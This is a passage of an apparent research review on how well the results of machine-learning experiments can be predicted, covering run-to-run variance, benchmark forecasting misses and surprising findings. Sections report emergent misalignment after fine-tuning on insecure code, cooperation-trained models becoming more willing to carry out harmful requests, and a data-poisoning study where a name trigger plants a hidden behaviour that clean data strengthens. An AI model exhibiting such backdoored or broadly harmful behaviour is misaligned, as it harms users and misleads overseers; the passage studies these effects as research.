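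A researcher can sometimes avoid predicting test scores. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. A researcher comparing two designs can therefore choose the one that reaches a given loss with less computation. This method doesn't work for comparing training datasets, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

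### Ranking datasets with small models

To choose training data, researchers only need to rank the options. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often they could identify the better of two datasets using small models. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better test scores at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the seeds.

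Training models with 150 million parameters on both datasets in a pair identified the better one about 80% of the time. Each run used about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. Foster and colleagues' pilot experiments were about as accurate, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating to the large one. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of compute. Extrapolation can exaggerate small errors, as it did in the comparison of transformer designs, and it also requires runs at several sizes.

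Some tests were much easier to predict than others. Very small models could rank the datasets on a set of easy science questions. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions were poor until the researchers used partly trained versions of the full-size models. Measuring the probability that a small model gives to the right answer, instead of its accuracy, improved predictions considerably. With this measure, over 80% of the decisions were correct on five benchmarks, including two on programming, using 0.01% of the computing of a full-size run.

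An accuracy of 80% is enough to choose which datasets to test at a larger scale, but not to make a long series of decisions without such tests. *DataDecide* compared only datasets, and its largest models were small by current standards, so it doesn't address the skeptics' examples of methods that fail in small models but work in large ones.

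## Random variation between identical runs as a limit on prediction

When a researcher trains a model twice with the same code, data and settings, the two scores usually differ a little. The difference comes from random choices that a description of the experiment leaves out, so no forecaster can predict it from the description. The size of the difference varies greatly between kinds of training.

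### Where the variation comes from

A training program usually gives the network random starting weights (parameters) and shuffles the data, and it may also crop or flip images at random. GPUs also introduce variation because they often change the order in which they add numbers from one run to the next to save time. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on that order.

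*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured these sources of variation one at a time, training a small classifier 100 times for each source on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.22 when only the chip's arithmetic varied, and 0.26 when everything varied.

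The sources have similar effects because training magnifies any difference. Each correction to the weights depends on their current values, so two slightly different networks receive slightly different corrections and move further apart. Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept everything else the same. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The gap then closed, and both finished at about 90%. Over many runs, this change produced about as much variation in final accuracy as any other source.

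In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) also found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to lead a network to a different solution. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen still found nearly the full variation when random choices differed only after the first 50 of 500 epochs. These results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept all later steps identical, whereas Summers and Dinneen introduced new differences at every later step. The distance between networks also didn't grow exponentially, unlike in a simple chaotic system.

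A researcher can make a run repeatable by fixing every random choice and using slower, exactly reproducible arithmetic. This doesn't make the result predictable, because the result then depends on one arbitrary set of choices, and nobody knows a quicker way to work out their effect than doing the run.

Some of the variation comes from the test instead of the model. Two equally good models get different questions wrong, so their scores on a limited number of questions differ by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But the run that did best on one half of the test images was not above average on the other half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points.

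For tasks with two categories, Jordan derived a simple approximation for this test noise:

variance of the test score ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test examples).

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation between identical runs is about 0.22 percentage points, and a test set four times as large would halve it.

A longer test doesn't remove variation that comes from real differences in quality between the models. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each. The smaller version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but little of that reflected real differences in quality. The larger version's scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and Jordan estimated that 2.08 would remain even with unlimited test data.

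### The highest possible R²

Suppose an idea would give an average result of μ over many runs, and a particular run differs from that average by ε. The measured result is Y = μ + ε. If luck is unrelated to the quality of the idea, the variances add:

Var(Y) = Var(μ) + Var(ε).

As with measurement noise in other sciences, a forecaster who knows every μ still cannot predict ε, so the highest possible R² is

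Var(μ)/Var(Y) = 1 − Var(ε)/Var(Y).

If noise makes up a fifth of the total variance, the limit is 0.8. Yan, White and colleagues (2021) describe the same limit in *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves*. Averaging four runs of each idea reduces the noise variance from 0.20 to 0.05 of the original total, which raises the limit to 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94.

A forecaster's R² is easier to interpret when compared with this limit. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an R² of 0.49 in Bansal and colleagues' test, which would be 61% of the predictable variation if the limit were 0.8. The real limit there was probably higher, since two separately written programs for the same idea usually gave similar results. In TasteVal, too, recent models fell well short of the measured noise floor, so chance accounts for only part of their error.

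The limit also depends on how different the ideas are. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) reports 90 very short pretraining runs, covering six settings, three training times and five seeds. Training time accounted for 60% of the variance, the settings for 27%, and their interaction for 11%. The seed and all remaining noise accounted for less than 2%. If we exclude the separate effect of training time but keep the interaction, the highest possible R² is about 0.96. But the six settings included the best and worst from earlier tests. If the predictable differences had a twentieth of the variance and the noise stayed the same, the limit would be about 0.54. Researchers refining an already good model often work with differences that small.

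Programs written separately for the same idea can also differ, and *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) separates this source of noise from the effect of the seed. If J programs each run with K seeds, the variance of the idea's average score is

σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK),

where σ_M² is the variance between programs and σ_R² the variance between seeds. Suppose both equal 1 and the researcher can afford four runs. Running one program four times gives a variance of 1.25, while running four separately written programs once each gives 0.5. Repeating the same program can never reduce the first term, so a researcher may reject a good idea because of one poor program, even after many runs.

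### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, and a change improves the average result by δ. With n runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To limit false alarms to 5%, the researcher accepts only differences at least 1.96 times that large. For a real improvement to pass this test 80% of the time, δ must be larger still, by another 0.84 standard deviations. So δ = 2.8σ√(2/n), which gives

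n ≈ 16(σ/δ)².

The table also shows how often the better version wins if the researcher runs each version only once.

| Real difference | Runs of each version | Better version wins a single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 92% |
| σ | 16 | 76% |
| σ/2 | 63 | 64% |
| σ/5 | 393 | 56% |

The last column also shows the highest pairwise accuracy a perfect forecaster could get when single runs decide which answer is right. A forecaster with 69% accuracy would be close to the best possible on pairs that differ by σ, but poor on pairs that differ by 2σ.

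*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula with a σ of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each version, and detecting a gain of 2 points, which is typical of published results, takes about a hundred. Hardly any team does that many runs. Using the same seed for both versions probably doesn't help much, because the change being tested alters the weights, and training then magnifies the difference.

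To estimate the effect of doing too few runs, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the noise on five tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, changing one source at a time in 200 runs. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and automatic searches for good settings caused about as much as starting weights. The total noise was about as large as a typical published improvement.

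They then simulated researchers who run each method once and accept any gain at least as large as a typical published one. These researchers accepted about 10% of the methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were clearly better. When the simulated researchers instead ran each method 50 times and used a test that accounts for the noise, those rates fell to about 5% and 30%.

### How much results vary in different kinds of training

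Pretraining is usually stable across random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs at the largest size, where the loss suddenly rose during training. However, models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. The two bad runs were also hard to spot in advance. A method based on statistics of the weights needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

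Fine-tuning results can vary much more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model learning to reason in Greek scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the study tested. The weakest run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its low score.

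Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ. The standard deviation here was 4.4 points, but if scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 2 to 28. The number of runs a researcher needs depends on σ², so it could differ more than a hundredfold between the two ends of that interval. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs happened to agree closely, and the estimated uncertainty grew when the researchers added 17 more.

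In reinforcement learning on language models, the variation between runs that differ only in random seed is large in some studies and small in others. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behavior depended on its written reasoning. When the reward was for accuracy, three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with one run could have concluded that the effect was positive or that it was negative. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model learning to program had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points across three seeds. Even with that little noise, it would take hundreds of runs to establish a difference between two of the study's settings, which averaged 61.7% and 61.6%.

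Results vary especially widely between identical runs for agents that learn to play games or control simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that reliable comparisons on a benchmark of 26 Atari games needed 50 to 100 runs, which is too many for most projects. Researchers had often assumed that 20 or 30 would be enough.

A language model's score on a reasoning test can vary between runs even without retraining, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME'24, a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly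 would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points from luck alone. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Most of those built on a small DeepSeek model showed no significant gain over it. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but in the retest its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the original. DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, was the only one with robust gains across tests. Someone who based forecasts on the published scores would have expected improvements that were mostly due to chance.

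This kind of noise takes relatively little computing to reduce, because testing a model ten times takes far less than training it ten times. But repeated testing doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

### When runs split into successes and failures

The formulas for the number of runs assume that results cluster around an average. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) checked this with 100 runs on each of 59 robot-control tasks, using two common learning methods. Only about a third of the distributions were consistent with a bell curve. Others were lopsided or had two peaks. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs with one method failed. The failed runs' scores fell outside the range usually reported, which is the average plus or minus one standard deviation.

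Suppose 70% of runs score 90 and 30% score 0. The average is 63, a score that no run gets. If a researcher runs two identical versions once each, one will succeed and the other fail 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and their scores will differ by 90 points. A useful forecast here gives the probability of success, and a useful change might raise that probability without improving the successful runs.

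Such splits can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs formed one group that did well and another that did badly. The improvement with size looked smooth with some seeds and abrupt with others. If larger models are simply more likely to land in the good group, a researcher who trains one model of each size will see a jump between neighboring sizes whose runs land in different groups.

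When runs differ this much, a researcher can train several models and keep the best. With a 70% success rate, three runs will include at least one success 97% of the time. This helps with the larger BERT model, where lucky runs were really better, but not with Jordan's image classifier, whose lucky runs were no better on new images.

### When a forecast is more accurate than a run

Random variation between identical runs limits how accurately anyone can predict the result of a single run. But researchers choosing between ideas usually want to know the average effect, because they will use the idea in later runs with other seeds. They can predict that average despite the noise, and a forecast of it can be more accurate than an experiment.

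A predictor can estimate a design's average result more accurately than a single real run does. Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, using about 423,000 small image classifiers with different designs, each trained three times. They trained a predictor on one run of each design and compared its predictions with the average of the other two runs. The predictions were off by 0.34 percentage points on average, while the first run was off by 0.45. Training on similar designs had helped the predictor separate random variation from real differences. It still beat single runs when trained on only about 21,500 designs, a twentieth of the collection. On a much larger family of designs, Yan and colleagues found that their predictor ranked 500 designs better than the average of four real runs did.

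Both predictors learned from thousands of closely related examples, which a researcher with a new kind of idea doesn't have. But their results show that a single run can be an unreliable test of a good forecast. If the two differ, the run may be misleading, and skipping it would have done little harm.

A run can add information even when the forecast is more accurate than a single run. Suppose the standard deviation between identical runs, σ, is 1 point and the forecast of their average has a typical error of 0.7. If the two errors are independent, the best weighted average of the forecast and one run has a typical error of about 0.57. Whether that improvement is worth waiting for the run depends on the decision it would inform.

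A company can't rely on averages in this way for its largest training run, because it will use the one model that the run produces. If two runs in ten go wrong, as they did at the largest model size in PolyPythias, the company could forecast the average accurately and still not know whether its own run will be one of them.

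## Deep learning results that experts did not expect

Even without random variation, forecasters would miss some results because hardly anyone thought them possible. People can't easily judge from memory how often this happens, because once they know a result, they tend to believe they would have predicted it.

### Measuring surprise

Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) found that people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated what they would have known without that information. *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) found the same bias in people who read about scientific experiments and their results. One replication of the 1975 study succeeded and two failed, but a 2021 replication of the 1977 study, with 608 participants, succeeded. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*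 (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

The safest evidence of surprise is therefore a forecast that someone recorded beforehand. If the forecast gave a probability p to what then happened, the surprise in bits is

−log₂ p.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. That is a surprise of 5.4 bits, where an outcome with a 50% forecast carries one bit and each halving of the probability adds another. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so it would take a series of such surprises to prove that the forecasts were bad.

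Collecting forecasts takes little effort. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent would meet their highest standard for a research paper. Their estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Someone in the group could therefore honestly say "I expected that" after any result, so everyone's forecast has to be recorded. Paying forecasters can encourage care, but only if the amount depends enough on accuracy. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) offered experts up to $50 each to predict how much AI would change the time programmers need, but an estimate that was off by 0.2 still earned $48.

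### Benchmark scores that rose faster than forecast

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest with prizes for forecasting the best AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems, and another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and professional forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than forecast for video recognition and somewhat slower for resisting deliberately altered images.

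The contest's website limited how wide a forecast could be, which made the misses look worse but doesn't explain them. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast for 2026. Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters, but none had registered a forecast.

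Timing exaggerated the surprise on MATH. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the forecasting question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The 169 domain experts and superforecasters in a larger tournament the same year also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened. The table converts them into bits.

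| Result | Superforecasters | Surprise | Domain experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so the four errors are not independent. The forecasters also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

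People can correct for this kind of surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for the following year. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well. But the correction doesn't always last. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that predictions made in mid-January about the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative by early March.

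### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Predicting it would have meant anticipating a different kind of result, rather than estimating how much a known quantity would change, as forecasters do in benchmark contests.

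*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. After publication, some people on Twitter called the result obvious. The commentary *On emergent misalignment* quotes a reply from Owain Evans, one of the researchers, that the people surveyed had not known the results and had not expected them.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two behaviors a model could learn from training on bad medical advice: giving bad medical advice, or being harmful in general. Models learned the narrow behavior only when the researchers penalized them for changing their answers on other subjects. For the same size of change to the weights, the general behavior fitted the training data better, and its fit worsened less when the weights were slightly disturbed. These differences are a plausible explanation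 for why models learn the general behavior, but Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their measures predict how a model will generalize.

A later paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw harmful answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers, and the quick cure disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths. A surprising finding can therefore be partly an artifact, and a forecaster who did not predict it may have been right.

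*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such side effects can be predicted. The researchers pushed three language models toward each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other 23 changed. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the changes without seeing any results. Its best forecasts for fine-tuning had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes. Predictions based on the same fine-tuning of the other models reached 0.71, and predictions based on instructing a model to display the trait, which requires no training, reached 0.58. As with Foster and colleagues' five-minute pilots, an experiment that took little compute predicted the results better than reasoning alone.

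Some side effects in Hunter and colleagues' study also contradicted expectations from human psychology. Models trained to be cooperative became less agreeable and more willing to carry out harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some individual effects may be due to chance, but the correlations cover hundreds of pairs.

### Three results that contradicted common belief

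Nobody seems to have collected forecasts for the older surprising results in deep learning, so the evidence that they surprised experts comes from what theory or common practice implied at the time.

Adversarial examples are the best-known unexpected result in deep learning. Researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel almost any image by adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern. This was unexpected because classifiers did well on new photographs by 2013, and it was natural to assume that a change too small to see would not affect them. A simple linear model accounts for much of the effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m and adds the results. If every pixel shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by εmn. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is about 150,000, so with ε and m both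 0.01 the total rises by 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the total by only about 0.04, so tests with random noise would have missed the problem.

Statisticians expected test error to follow the textbook curve, falling and then rising as a model grows, because a model with too many parameters fits the noise in its training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) demonstrated double descent, in which the error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training example and then falls again as the model grows further.

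Linear regression shows the same peak. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of training examples, and σ² the variance of the noise in the training answers. If the features are independent and equally variable, and the method picks the smallest weights that fit, noise adds approximately

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

to the test error on a large problem. That is σ² at γ = 0.5, 9σ² at 0.9, 10σ² at 1.1 and only 0.5σ² at 3. Near γ = 1, only one set of weights fits the data, however extreme it is. With more features, many sets fit, and the method can choose a moderate one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent, and cautions that larger models do not always generalize better.

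Grokking, reported in 2022, was an unexpected effect of training time instead of size. Researchers trained small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks soon memorized the training examples but did little better than guess on the rest of the table. Researchers would ordinarily stop there, and a forecast fitted to the long flat stretch of accuracy that followed would also have favored stopping. But when training continued for perhaps a hundred times as long, accuracy on the unseen examples rose to nearly 100%. The usual explanation is that a network finds a memorized solution first, while a steady pressure toward small weights slowly favors a general rule.

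### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program normally rewards a language model for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random instead, and the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The obvious forecast for random rewards would have been no improvement, because they contain no information about which answers are right.

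Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a probability of 90% can rise without restriction. Random rewards push the probabilities of both common and rare text up and down, and clipping makes the overall effect favor what the model already does often. This model reasoned by writing computer code, which it did not run, in 65% of its answers, and that share grew to over 90%.

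Others suspected that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on the Qwen model but found little or no benefit for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that training helped with things like answer format.

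Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated problems. The paper compared two versions of the model OLMo-2, from just before and just after its developers began training it on more focused data. Both versions trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version generated the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, while the earlier version's rose by 2.9. The gain therefore depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the answers it trains on.

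Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random text. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but never passed 23% without it. However, the 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and picking that run required the correct answers, which were not used for the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* still calls the explanation an open question.

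A researcher who skipped every experiment whose result they could predict with 95% confidence would probably have skipped training with random rewards and missed this result. Few predictions in machine learning look safer than the prediction that random rewards won't improve a model.

### Poisoned data that clean data strengthens

An attacker can poison a training set by adding examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger, such as a particular name. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples can strengthen the poison, although researchers expected them to weaken it or leave it unchanged.

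Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, an effect also described by Anthropic, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, a copy trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

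The same pattern appeared without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The network then called 9.8% of other digits with the patch a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

A regression model with two features, the task and the trigger, reproduces the effect. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so training can attribute the trait to either, and it favors the task because the task is the stronger signal. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The model predicts that the share of the trait that passes to the student is

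L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, and a and c describe how strongly training resists each attribution. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with 100,000 clean ones.

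The agreement with the measured 72% is less impressive than it looks, because Clarke and colleagues chose a and c for illustration after seeing the results. With the same values and 30,000 examples in total, the formula predicts the strongest effect when about half the examples are poisoned, but in the experiment the effect was strongest at 30%. A lower q would move the predicted peak toward 30%. The formula also cannot explain why another model, Gemma, learned the trait from poisoned examples alone when there were enough of them.

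### Size, direction and questions nobody asked

Forecasters made different kinds of errors in these cases. For MATH and MMLU, they all expected scores to improve but misjudged by how much. A forecaster can reduce such errors by widening the forecast distribution or raising its average, as Steinhardt did in the second year.

In double descent and the poisoned data, people were wrong about the direction of an effect. They expected more of something to hurt and it helped, or the reverse. Random rewards were a similar surprise, because they raised a score that people expected to stay the same. These errors are more serious for anyone who skips experiments, because getting the direction wrong leads to the wrong choice even when the effect is small. But someone could at least have posed each question in advance and put a probability on the answer.

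Hardly anyone had thought to ask whether adversarial examples, grokking or emergent misalignment would occur. The formula for surprise doesn't apply to these results, because there was no predicted probability to put into it. Betley and colleagues could survey experts about emergent misalignment only because they already knew which question to ask.

Any method that scores proposed experiments on a stated measure will miss results of this sort. Suppose a forecaster had predicted exactly what share of a model's programs would be insecure after fine-tuning on insecure code. A researcher who skipped the run because of that prediction would not have learned that the fine-tuning also changes the model's answers about other subjects. Even an R² of 1 on past experiments would not rule out such a miss, because it covers only what the researchers chose to measure.

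A longer list of measures helps somewhat. Hunter and colleagues' table of 24 traits turns many possible side effects into questions a forecaster can answer, though people still had to choose the traits. *Training model to predict its own generalization* reports that the tool it describes has not yet been validated on hard-to-predict cases, partly because its developers lack a large enough collection of them.

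### Whether a better theorist would have foreseen them

Skeptics can cite these cases to support Kelly's argument that thought cannot replace missing data. Expert opinion, statistical theory and ordinary practice all led to wrong expectations, and people discovered this by running experiments.

Several of the results follow from simple models. Double descent appears in linear regression, adversarial examples in a weighted sum, and the strengthening of poisoned data in a regression with two features. Clarke and colleagues note that the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, published in 1972, contains the same idea as the last of these. In that model, if one of two cues later appears without the outcome, the other can become more strongly associated with the outcome. A theorist who connected these ideas in time could have suspected the poisoning result without new data.

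Hindsight bias weakens this reply. Someone who knows the answer also knows which simple model to pick, but before the experiment other models would have seemed just as reasonable. The textbook curve that double descent contradicted was also a simple theory with good evidence behind it. For random rewards, researchers still disagree more than a year after seeing the result. A fairer test would record what each explanation predicts about new cases. Soligo and colleagues say they have not done this for their own explanation.

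Foreseeing a possibility is also easier than being sure of it. A theorist with the two-feature model in 2025 might have given the strengthening effect a 20% chance instead of 1%, which would have reduced the surprise from 6.6 bits to 2.3. That estimate would have been a good reason to run the experiment rather than skip it.

There is little evidence on how much progress came from surprises. The most direct evidence is Steinhardt's check of his own reasoning about the MATH benchmark. In July 2022 he listed possible sources of improvement and judged that a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. Over the next year the record rose by about 18 points, to 69.6%, mostly through sources on his list, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. He had overlooked that larger models would also train on more data.

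The year before was a surprise in the sense that the forecast missed. The record rose 63 points over the two years, and 43 of them came in that year, when the forecasters had expected about 6. But Minerva's gain also came largely from familiar steps, including further training of a large model on mathematical text. The forecasters underestimated how well existing methods would work.

Two years of scores on one benchmark are not enough to settle the question, and benchmark scores often fail to reflect discoveries that change what researchers measure. Discovering adversarial examples and emergent misalignment did not raise MATH scores, but it led researchers to test models for failures they had not been looking for. A company that wants higher scores on established benchmarks could therefore skip many experiments and miss little, but a team studying how models misbehave would miss much more.

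## Whether predictions stay accurate as research moves to new ideas

A forecaster learns from past experiments, but researchers want forecasts for ideas nobody has tried. Accuracy tends to fall the more those ideas differ from the ones already tested. Researchers also act on the highest forecasts, which are more likely than the rest to be too high.

### Why the highest forecast is usually too high

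Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. In their example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 16 options the average shortfall would be about 1.8, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

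The same thing happens when the options really differ. Suppose the true gains of 16 ideas have a standard deviation of 1, and each forecast adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The highest forecast averages 2.5, but the idea behind it gains only 1.25 on average. A researcher with enough past results can correct for this by halving every forecast.

If the ideas are unfamiliar and the typical error doubles, the highest forecast rises to 3.9, while the real gain falls to 0.8. A researcher who still halves the forecasts will expect a gain of about 2. In a list that mixes familiar and unfamiliar ideas, the highest forecast will usually be for an unfamiliar one, because those forecasts vary more.

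Halving every forecast doesn't change the ranking, so this bias matters mainly to a researcher who skips the experiment. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomized experiments, likewise finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

Considering more ideas does little to make up for weak forecasts. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, work this out for the case where gains and forecasts follow bell curves. If their correlation is r, pairwise accuracy is

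1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

so an accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, and 79.4% to 0.80. The weaker forecaster would need 907 ideas to find one as good, on average, as the stronger forecaster finds among 8.

### How much past records help

One way to keep a forecaster up to date is to show it recent results. Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps a research world model, which predicts the result of a proposed experiment without running it. They collected records of 2,653 real experiments, which together took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours. The experiments came from nine settings, each with its own starting model, data, budget and test. The researchers put the records in the prompt of the forecaster, Claude Opus 5, and did not train it further.

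Records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation for untried changes from 0.51 to 0.77.

| Setting | Past records | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
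| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

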